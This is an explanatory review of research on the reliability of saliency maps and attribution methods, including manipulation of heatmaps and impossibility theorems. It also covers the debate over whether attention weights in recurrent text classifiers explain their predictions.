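The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the gradient of the logit changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Because g can be any function, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

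For example, let two classes have the logits (x₁, 0). The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0), and the probabilities depend only on x₁. Adding g = 5·x₂ to both logits gives (x₁ + 5·x₂, 5·x₂), and the gradient of the first logit becomes (1, 5). A gradient map then ranks x₂ well above x₁, although x₂ has no effect on either probability. Integrated Gradients has the same problem, since its scores at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero change from (1, 0) to (1, 5).

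Explaining the difference between the two logits avoids this, because the difference is x₁ in both versions. Explaining the probability also works, because its gradient is P(1)·P(2)·(1, 0) with or without g. The same holds with more classes.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a trained image network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner almost regardless of the class, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

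Nobody would make this alteration by accident, but the usual training loss doesn't prevent it, because the loss depends only on the probabilities. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and very different logit gradients, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients in ordinary networks look meaningful when they could be arbitrary. They suggest reading exp(S_c) as a measure of how common an image is within class c, up to a constant. The logit's gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical of the class, rather than which changes distinguish it from other classes. In their experiments, gradients became more structured when they trained networks to bring this implied distribution closer to the real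 one, and less structured when they did the opposite. Training for a closer match lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from 78.01% to 72.20%. They also recommend that removal tests record probabilities or accuracy instead of relying on logits alone.

This doesn't mean that maps of probabilities are always better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-based methods tended to do better with probabilities and integration-based methods with logits, while results for gradient-based methods fluctuated. For comparing two classes, the difference between their logits seems safest, because it removes g without involving the softmax.

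### Shifting the input

A similar change is possible at the other end of the network. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant m to every input and subtract w·m from the constant term b of each unit in the first layer:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

Each unit receives the same total as before, so the two networks make identical predictions. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate.

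To see the effect on the maps, suppose a network takes a single pixel x and computes 2x, where black is 0 and white is 1. If we subtract 1 from every pixel value, so that black is −1 and white is 0, a network that computes 2x + 2 makes the same predictions.

| Method | White pixel, before and after | Black pixel, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
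| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 2 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern on the digits. Plain gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produced different maps. SmoothGrad maps changed only when the maps from the underlying method did.

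A black baseline worked for the uniform shift because the value that represents black moved with the image. It failed when they instead added a checkerboard pattern to every digit. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with every baseline they tried. They also worked backwards from a drawing of a cat to find a shift that would make gradient times input return a chosen map for one digit.

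This objection to Integrated Gradients can be answered by changing the baseline. After the checkerboard is added to every image, the checkerboard itself represents a black picture. With the checkerboard as the baseline, the difference between input and baseline is the same as before, and so is the map. The problem comes from using a default baseline without checking what it depicts. Gradient times input can't be corrected this way because its baseline is always zero.

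### Small changes to the picture

Maps can also change when the network stays the same and the picture barely changes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested this on 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly. They randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same and the confidence hardly changed, but the maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all changed considerably. For each method, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000.

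For comparison, two unrelated maps of a picture with 50,000 pixels would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Random noise also left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so in ordinary use the general area a map highlights is more dependable than its individual pixels.

Deliberate changes altered the maps more. Ghorbani and colleagues took up to 300 small steps to search for the change of a given size that would alter the map most. In one photograph, which the network still classified as a trailer truck, they moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

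Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map in advance. For two photographs, say of a dog and a cat, they altered the dog's picture to minimise

‖h(x′) − h*‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered picture, h(x′) its map, h* the cat's map and f the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the cat's, and the second keeps the output in place. The constant γ sets the balance between them. After a few thousand steps, the altered picture still looked like the original dog, but its map closely resembled the cat's. They did this for 100 pictures with each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's classification never changed, and the median change in its output was around 0.001.

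Ghorbani and colleagues stress that each map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input. The maps differ because that sensitivity differs between two nearly identical pictures, not because the gradient was miscalculated. This doesn't help a doctor who expects two indistinguishable scans to have similar explanations. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues on theoretical grounds that whoever trains a model can also train it to give misleading maps.

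### Curvature

Moving the input by a small amount δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has H = 0, so its gradient is the same everywhere. In a curved function, many tiny changes can add up. Ghorbani and colleagues consider the function S = φ(w·x), where φ is a smooth curve and w has length 1. The gradient's relative change is then (w·δ)·φ″/φ′. If the weights are all of equal size and each of the d input values moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε·√d. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, w·δ is 388 times ε.

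In this simple function, every score changes by the same factor, so a rescaled heatmap would look the same. The change also moves the prediction. To see how a map's pattern can change while the prediction stays put, Dombrowski and colleagues look at all the inputs that give the same output. These inputs form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. They prove that

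‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ|·d(p, p₀),

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance along the surface and λ is the strongest curvature in the area.

The function f = x₁² + x₂² has the same output, 0.0001, at (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Its gradient is (0.02, 0) at the first point and (0, 0.02) at the second, so all the importance moves from x₁ to x₂. Both points lie on a circle of radius 0.01, which has a curvature of 100, and the quarter circle between them is 0.0157 long. The unit gradient can therefore change by at most 100 × 0.0157 = 1.57 between the two points, and it actually changes by 1.41.

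In a ReLU network, the surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βz)), which rounds off the kink. A smaller β lowers the maximum possible curvature. They use the smoothed network only to compute the map, and the original network still makes the prediction. With β around 1, this recovered the original maps from manipulated pictures. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but typically needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one. The theorem covers only the plain gradient, though smoothing also helped the other methods in their experiments.

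After smoothing, the map describes a smoothed network rather than the one that made the prediction. If the original network reacts sharply to tiny changes, the stable map hides that.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

The opposite problem arises when one map fits two models that behave differently. Consider two functions of a single feature, at x = 1 with a baseline of 0:

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x².

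Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 1 in both cases, and Integrated Gradients gives that value. The slope of f₂ is 3 − 4x, which averages 1 between 0 and 1 but is −1 at x = 1, where the slope of f₁ is 1. Increasing x to 1.1 raises f₁ to 1.1 and lowers f₂ to 0.88. If x were an applicant's savings and the output a loan score, the applicant could not tell from the attribution whether saving more would raise the score.

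Models can also behave identically near the input and get different scores. Let f₃(x) equal x from 0.5 upwards and 9x − 4 below that. Near x = 1 it equals f₁, but its score is 5 because its output at the baseline is −4.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs are not confined to hand-picked functions. Their main theorem concerns someone who has only a feature's score and wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows as that feature varies within a set distance of its present value. It makes three main assumptions:

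- The method satisfies completeness. It is also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The feature varies continuously around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. For each of the two behaviours, it includes models that behave that way near the input and continue elsewhere with two linear pieces. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this.

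Under these assumptions, no rule that uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Let a be such a rule's lowest chance of being right on any model whose output rises with the feature, and b its lowest chance on any model whose output falls. By the theorem, a + b ≤ 1, and a coin toss already reaches this limit with a = b = 0.5.

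The proof uses the same trick as f₃. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can build a model that depends only on this feature and has both. The score is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline, and changing the function far from the input can shift that average by any amount without affecting the behaviour nearby. A rising model and a falling model can therefore share a score, and a rule that uses only the score must treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability q, it is right with probability q for the rising model and 1 − q for the falling one.

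The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, so the theorem does not apply to it. It also separates f₁ from f₂. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can fail too.

### How much the theorems rule out

The score is correct, since x contributed 1 to both f₁ and f₂ relative to the baseline. The theorem shows only that we can't infer sensitivity from this contribution.

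A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, and a network trained on real data may be nothing like that model. The theorem does not apply to linear models, for instance. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over models. They claim that for functions of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, any complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at x = 1 wrong between 25% and 50% of the time.

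The proposition's only stated condition on the baseline is that the average of xⁿ over it lies between 0.5 and 1, which seems too weak. With n = 2 and a single baseline value of 0.8, the sign is wrong for only about 2% of the functions, compared with 29% to 31% for a baseline distribution centred on zero. The proposition therefore shows that errors can be frequent in very simple models, but their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

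Their experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. They found the true answers by running the network on 20 copies of each example with different values of the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did so on images.

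The image result is narrow because each feature was a single pixel, while people usually read heatmaps by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiment doesn't show how well a bright region predicts the effect of changing that region.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a clinical example of the mistaken inference. In a study of cancer trials, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how a treatment affects survival. The theorem may not cover this case, because it assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, and a criterion is either applied or dropped. But a small example shows that the inference is still unsafe. Suppose the output is 1 if exactly one of two criteria applies, and 0 otherwise. Adding the first criterion raises the output by 1 if it is added before the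 second and lowers it by 1 if it is added after, so these changes average to a Shapley value of zero. Yet dropping it when both apply changes the output from 0 to 1.

Someone with access to the model can often answer such questions without a map. For f₂, running the model at 1 and at 1.1 shows that the output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can also detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. With such a limit, a sizeable change in the output can't be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range of values, so enough random samples will find it. In their example, they test whether changing ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs of the model, the test never gives a false alarm and detects more than 90% of sensitive models. The number of runs grows exponentially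 with the number of features, so this method works for a specific question about a few features but not for an open-ended search through an image.

A map also cannot always be both stable and useful for deciding whether to increase or decrease a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that maps which change continuously with the input can fail near a decision boundary. If increasing a feature helps on one side of the boundary and decreasing it helps on the other, the correct advice has to switch abruptly.

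*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) applies a similar argument to retraining. If two features are copies of each other in the data, one training run may produce a model that uses the first, and another a model that uses the second. Both models make the same predictions on the data, but a faithful ranking must put a different feature first for each. No ranking can therefore be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. The paper's survey of 77 public datasets found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

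The preprint's core argument is simple and sound, but it mostly concerns average importance over a dataset, not single predictions. The preprint also misdescribes a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It says they proved that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but the theorem is about methods that satisfy both.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs. Only one thought the scores were directly comparable between methods.

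Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method's top three features are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are income, age and debt, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on tables, text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. These two figures are not comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and the gradient methods scored individual pixels.

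Some of the disagreement arises because the methods are defined to measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients measure contribution. On a dataset for predicting rearrest, the methods within each pair agreed strongly, but agreement between the two pairs was consistently poor. A data scientist therefore has to decide which quantity matters before choosing between them.

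In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Agreement between several methods is weak evidence that their explanations are correct. For the function f₂, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x a score of 1, yet raising x lowers the output. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports an objection by Neely and colleagues that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is already close to ideal. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement adjustable when training a model. This may give users more consistent explanations, but agreement produced by training is even weaker evidence that the explanations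 are correct.

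## Do attention weights show which words a recurrent text classifier relied on?

Making a saliency map requires choosing among methods that often disagree. Attention weights seem to avoid this problem, because the network itself computes one for each word. In 2019, several groups tested whether these weights show which words mattered to a prediction. Most of the dispute that followed concerns recurrent networks that sort texts into classes.

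### A weight on a state

The encoder in these models is usually a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). It reads the text once in each direction, updating a vector at each word, and the two vectors at position i together form the hidden state hᵢ. With the attention layer described earlier, the logit is Σᵢ αᵢ (θ·hᵢ). A task such as rating film reviews has no question to compare the states with, so the query is either a fixed vector learned in training or absent.

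Because of the two readings, the state at any position can carry information about any word in the text. Suppose a text has two words with values x₁ and x₂, and the encoder produces states for which θ·h₁ = −2x₂ and θ·h₂ = −x₂. With fixed attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the logit is

0.9·(−2x₂) + 0.1·(−x₂) = −1.9x₂.

A heatmap would colour the first word nine times as strongly as the second, although the first word has no effect on the logit.

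A simpler encoder transforms each word separately. With the attention weights held fixed, the slope of the logit with respect to word t is then αₜ · θ·∂hₜ/∂xₜ, so the word's attention weight αₜ is a factor in the slope. For the LSTM, the slope is Σₛ αₛ · θ·∂hₛ/∂xₜ, which adds up the word's influence on every state, and αₜ appears in only one term of the sum.

### Do the weights agree with other measures?

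Jain and Wallace tested attention weights for two properties that they expected of a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should not produce the same prediction. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) later called the first property consistency and the second exclusivity.

To test consistency, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by the size of the gradient with the attention weights held fixed, and by how much the output changes when the word is removed (leave-one-out). They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

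On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the mean tau between attention and gradients was about 0.4 for the LSTM and 0.69 for the word-by-word encoder. On posts from 20 Newsgroups about baseball or hockey, the LSTM's mean tau was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other, little better than chance, while the word-by-word encoder's was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace expected this contrast, which arises partly because the word-by-word encoder's gradient contains the attention weight as a factor. Correlations with the leave-one-out measure were also higher for the word-by-word encoder, by about 0.375 on average.

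Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. They point out that a text's many irrelevant words could add noise to the rankings and lower every correlation. But noise alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because on almost all the datasets gradients and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than either did with attention. Attention may still pick out the same few top words and differ only in how it orders the rest. Jain and Wallace also concede that there is no particular value of tau above which weights become a reliable explanation.

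### Other weights, same output

To test the second property, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts the change was small even though one word had a large weight. For the film review with "what a waste of time", the median change was 0.006.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged:

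maximise JSD(α′, α), subject to |ŷ(α′) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01.

Here ŷ is the predicted probability in a two-class task, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of weights differ. It is 0 for identical sets and at most about 0.69, when no position has weight in both. For many texts, the search came close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was". Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that highlights either is misleading.

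The one clear exception was when the model inferred from a hospital discharge summary that the patient had diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis, so the prediction fails without them.

The search result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average of many numbers can reach the same value in many ways. Suppose three words have θ·h values of 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a logit of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. These two sets of weights have the largest possible divergence, and this could happen even if each state depended only on its own word. The IMDb film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, which leaves far more ways to change the weights without changing the logit. The shuffling result is harder to dismiss, because random changes to the weights would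 usually change the output unless the states are similar or their differences cancel.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but raised two objections to the other experiments. First, the component that computes the attention weights is trained with the rest of the model, so weights inserted by hand don't belong to any trained model. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that one model could produce them all. Second, attention provides an explanation, and finding another doesn't make it false ("existence does not entail exclusivity").

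Whether the first objection holds depends on what the experiment is meant to establish. Replacing the attention weights while keeping the states is a legitimate test of how much this network's output depends on those weights, but it doesn't show whether training could have produced the replacement weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed four other tests, using the two-class tasks.

Their first test trains the LSTM with uniform attention weights, so every state counts equally. If this barely lowers performance, the model doesn't need attention for the task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. The last four columns come from another test, which replaces the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately and averages its outputs using weights from various sources.

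| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Word-by-word, uniform | Word-by-word, own weights | Word-by-word, LSTM's weights | Word-by-word, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

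Classifiers with uniform attention weights scored nearly as well as those with learned weights on IMDb and SST. The gap was even smaller on two news tasks, including 20 Newsgroups (0.934 with uniform weights, 0.942 with learned ones), where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the news tasks as unsuitable for the debate, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a good reason not to generalise from those tasks, but it doesn't make the heatmap of a classifier trained on one of them any more trustworthy.

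Next, they trained eight models from different random starting points, or seeds, to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights stayed surprisingly similar on SST but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. Models from different seeds may also rely on different words, so a difference between their weights doesn't prove that either set is wrong.

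### Weights as a guide for another network

The word-by-word network can't see a word's neighbours. Wiegreffe and Pinter reason that if it does well with the LSTM's weights, those weights must contain some measure of each word's importance that doesn't depend on the LSTM. On all four tasks, the LSTM's weights worked better than weights the network learned itself, and those worked better than uniform weights. On Diabetes the scores were 0.753, 0.699 and 0.404, in that order. On SST they were within 0.012 of each other, so that task provides little evidence.

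The adversary's weights did much worse than the original ones on three tasks, but just as well on Anemia (0.932 and 0.931), where the model has to tell chronic from acute cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the many positive examples and the handful of telling words in each, which make helpful weights hard to replace. The adversary's weights were also closer to the original ones on this task than on the others.

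These results show that the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary, but weights that help a second network may still not show which words the first one relied on. After processing a whole review, an LSTM could put its weight on a full stop when the review is positive and on a comma when it is negative. The word-by-word network could learn this code and score well, even though neither punctuation mark had influenced the LSTM's prediction. Bibal and colleagues describe a related problem that Bai and colleagues call combinatorial shortcuts. If someone adds the same meaningless tokens to every document, the attention mechanism may learn to associate some of them with a particular class.

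### An adversary trained as a whole model

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

|ŷₐ − ŷ_b| − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b),

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is another measure of how much the weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. One set of parameters now had to produce the weights for all texts.

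Such adversaries existed for every task. On IMDb, one had an F1 of 0.906, changed the output by 0.014 on average and had weights that diverged from the originals by 0.405 (JSD). These adversaries were more constrained than the weights Jain and Wallace had found text by text. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the text-by-text search could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still spread its weight over several. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights can be manipulated, but that the earlier experiments considerably exaggerated how easily.

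With a larger λ, the IMDb adversary's divergence rose to 0.615, not far below the maximum, while its average change in output was still only 0.022. The word-by-word network scored only 0.700 when guided by this adversary's weights, although the adversary's own F1 was 0.905, slightly above the original LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor guidance as a sign that the adversary's weights are worse explanations than the original ones. The scores also show that an LSTM can classify reviews accurately with attention weights that are a poor guide to the informative words. They trained it to do so on purpose, and ordinary training may seldom have this result, but accuracy alone doesn't rule it out.

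According to Bibal and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The models still used those words to make predictions, but the words no longer showed up in the heatmaps.

### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether attention weights rank the hidden states correctly, leaving aside the encoder. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted product and film reviews into five or ten ratings, or questions into ten topics.

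Some of these models apply attention to whole sentences. With a recurrent encoder, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one. For 8.7% of the questions, the class changed only when the highest-weighted sentence was removed, and for 1.3% it changed only when the random one was. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the class. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is because a text often has several sentences that indicate its topic, and any one of them is enough to classify it.

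They then removed states one after another until the predicted class changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking the states by the gradient of the model's top class probability with respect to each attention weight often worked better than ranking them by the weights themselves. For every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking took fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

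Suppose, for example, that three states have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and θ·h values of 1, 4 and −4, and that a positive logit means a positive review. The logit is 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.9. Without the first state, the other weights are renormalized to 0.6 and 0.4 and the logit is 0.8, so the state with the largest weight hardly matters. Without the second, the logit falls to about −0.43 and the prediction becomes negative. The gradient of the logit with respect to each weight is θ·h, which attention weights leave out and which correctly ranks the second state highest.

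Serrano and Smith also compared models with recurrent encoders to models with convolutional encoders, which mix in only nearby words, and to models with no encoder. When attention covered individual words, the recurrent models often kept their prediction until most of the states had been removed. Convolutional models changed theirs much sooner, and models without an encoder sooner still. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits the idea that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many states.

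Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) are more favourable to attention in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured how much information hidden states carry about the model's output and compared this with the states' attention ranks. With a bidirectional LSTM and additive attention, the highest-ranked states tended to be the most informative, but the ranking became unreliable where weights were nearly equal. They grouped states by rank over a whole test set, so the result is an average and could hide many exceptions. It also applies to hidden states rather than words, and an informative state may have got its information from a distant word.

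### Keeping each state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, investigated why changing the attention weights has so little effect. Training rewards a classifier only for predicting the right class, so it does not push the encoder to preserve the word at each position. To see what the encoder's hidden states contained, they passed each one separately through the last layer. In an ordinary LSTM trained on news articles, a single state gave the predicted class a probability of 0.887 on average.

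If nearly every state leads to the same prediction, so does nearly every weighted average of them. Suppose each state in the "waste of time" review had a θ·h value of −4.6. The prediction would then be 0.01 whatever the attention weights were. The heatmaps that highlight "waste" and "was" would show only how the states were weighted, not which words had led every state to this prediction, so they would not be competing explanations.

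Tutek and Šnajder tried several ways of tying states to words. One adds a penalty to the training objective:

(δ/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²,

where eₜ is the vector for word t before encoding, T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. Another hides 15% of the words and trains the encoder to predict them as well as the class.

With the penalty, the average state's probability for the predicted class on news articles fell to 0.615, close to undecided. The models also became more sensitive to their attention weights. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered F1 (out of 100) by 13.4 points for an ordinary model and 43.3 for a tied model. Without shuffling, the tied model scored only 1.2 points lower than the ordinary one. On SST, shuffling lowered F1 by 5.0 points for the ordinary model and 18.0 for the tied model.

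A large loss shows that the output depends on the weights, but not that each weight reflects how much the classifier relied on the corresponding word. Tutek and Šnajder therefore also estimated how much information each state shares with its own word. This shared information increased too, but a state can preserve its own word and still contain information about others. Another problem is that their definition of faithfulness counts a word as relevant if a human reader would judge it relevant to the task. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this definition describes plausibility rather than faithfulness.

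The remedy may not extend to deeper networks. In preliminary experiments on IMDb, the ordinary model lost 13.4 points from shuffling with one LSTM layer and 1.4 with three, while the tied model lost 43.3 with one layer and 21.3 with three. The remedy also doesn't help to explain a classifier already in use, because it requires training a new one. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not sufficient to make attention a reliable explanation.

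Bibal and colleagues review other attempts. Mohankumar and colleagues made the hidden states more different from one another and reported more faithful and more plausible heatmaps. Concentrating attention on fewer words seems less promising. Meister and colleagues found that this generally lowers the agreement between attention and other measures, although a sparse heatmap is easier to read.

### Why not use a saliency method?

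In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) question the purpose of these repairs. Most papers in the debate are about which input words mattered most to a prediction, and are implicitly written for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and usually follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step, after the encoder has mixed the words. Computing a gradient takes only one additional backward pass. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients instead. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical analysis of a text classifier with a single attention layer.

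Bastings and Filippova are right about what saliency methods measure. In the two-word example, the gradient correctly assigns zero to the first word and −1.9 to the second, regardless of the attention weights. But saturation, the choice of baseline and evidence that appears twice can make saliency scores misleading for text, as they can for images. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge some of these weaknesses and do not endorse a particular method. They add that a list of word scores can hardly explain a deep network fully.

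*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared attention with five newer attribution methods and found no strong correlation with any of them. For a transformer, however, none of the methods correlated strongly with one another either, so if a low correlation disqualified attention, it would disqualify all the others too. *Order in the Court* (Neely and Schouten, 2021) had already argued that rank correlation is not an objective test unless someone knows the correct ranking. This weakens the consistency premise, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had not challenged.

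*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tests saliency methods on text classifiers with known shortcuts, which provide the ground truth that is usually missing. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed found the shortcuts better than those it had considered superior. A developer who follows Bastings and Filippova's advice therefore still has to choose a method and check it. Saliency methods still seem a better starting point than attention for an LSTM, because their scores refer to words, which can be deleted or replaced to test the scores directly. Bibal and colleagues reply that attention would be a convenient explanation because the model learns it anyway, but this doesn't show that a given model's attention weights are faithful.

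### Facts and definitions

Bibal and colleagues find that the two original papers agree on the correlation experiments but strongly disagree about what alternative weights mean. Fairly little of that disagreement is about facts. Both sides accept that an LSTM can give nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. They differ over how freely the weights can vary, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's whole-model adversary gives the more realistic estimate of the variation that training can produce.

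The larger disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to definitions that only require an explanation to be a plausible account of a decision. Under such a definition, a second explanation doesn't count against the first, and the right test is to ask people whether an explanation is plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense under a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to show how the inputs led to the output. Under that definition, they also advise caution to anyone looking for the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model in its attention weights.

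A faithful explanation need not be unique. If two phrases are each enough for a prediction, an explanation that names only one can be true but incomplete. The more basic problem with an LSTM's attention heatmap is that a large weight on one word may reflect information from another. This problem would remain even if no other weights gave the same prediction.

Grimsley and colleagues reject attention as a causal explanation altogether. As Bibal and colleagues summarize it, the argument is that the link between the attention layer and the output can't be isolated from the rest of the model. That seems too strong for these LSTMs. They compute the hidden states before the weights, so Jain and Wallace could hold the states fixed and change only the weights. However, this doesn't preserve the normal relation between the two.

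It remains unclear whether the results apply to tasks with two texts, such as answering a question about an article. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found attention much more important in such tasks, where altering the weights greatly reduced performance and the weights agreed better with other measures of importance. But Jain and Wallace found correlations between attention weights and gradients of only 0.20 for questions about CNN news articles and between 0.17 and 0.30 for three sets of simple artificial questions. A model's performance can depend on its attention weights even if those weights don't rank the words correctly.

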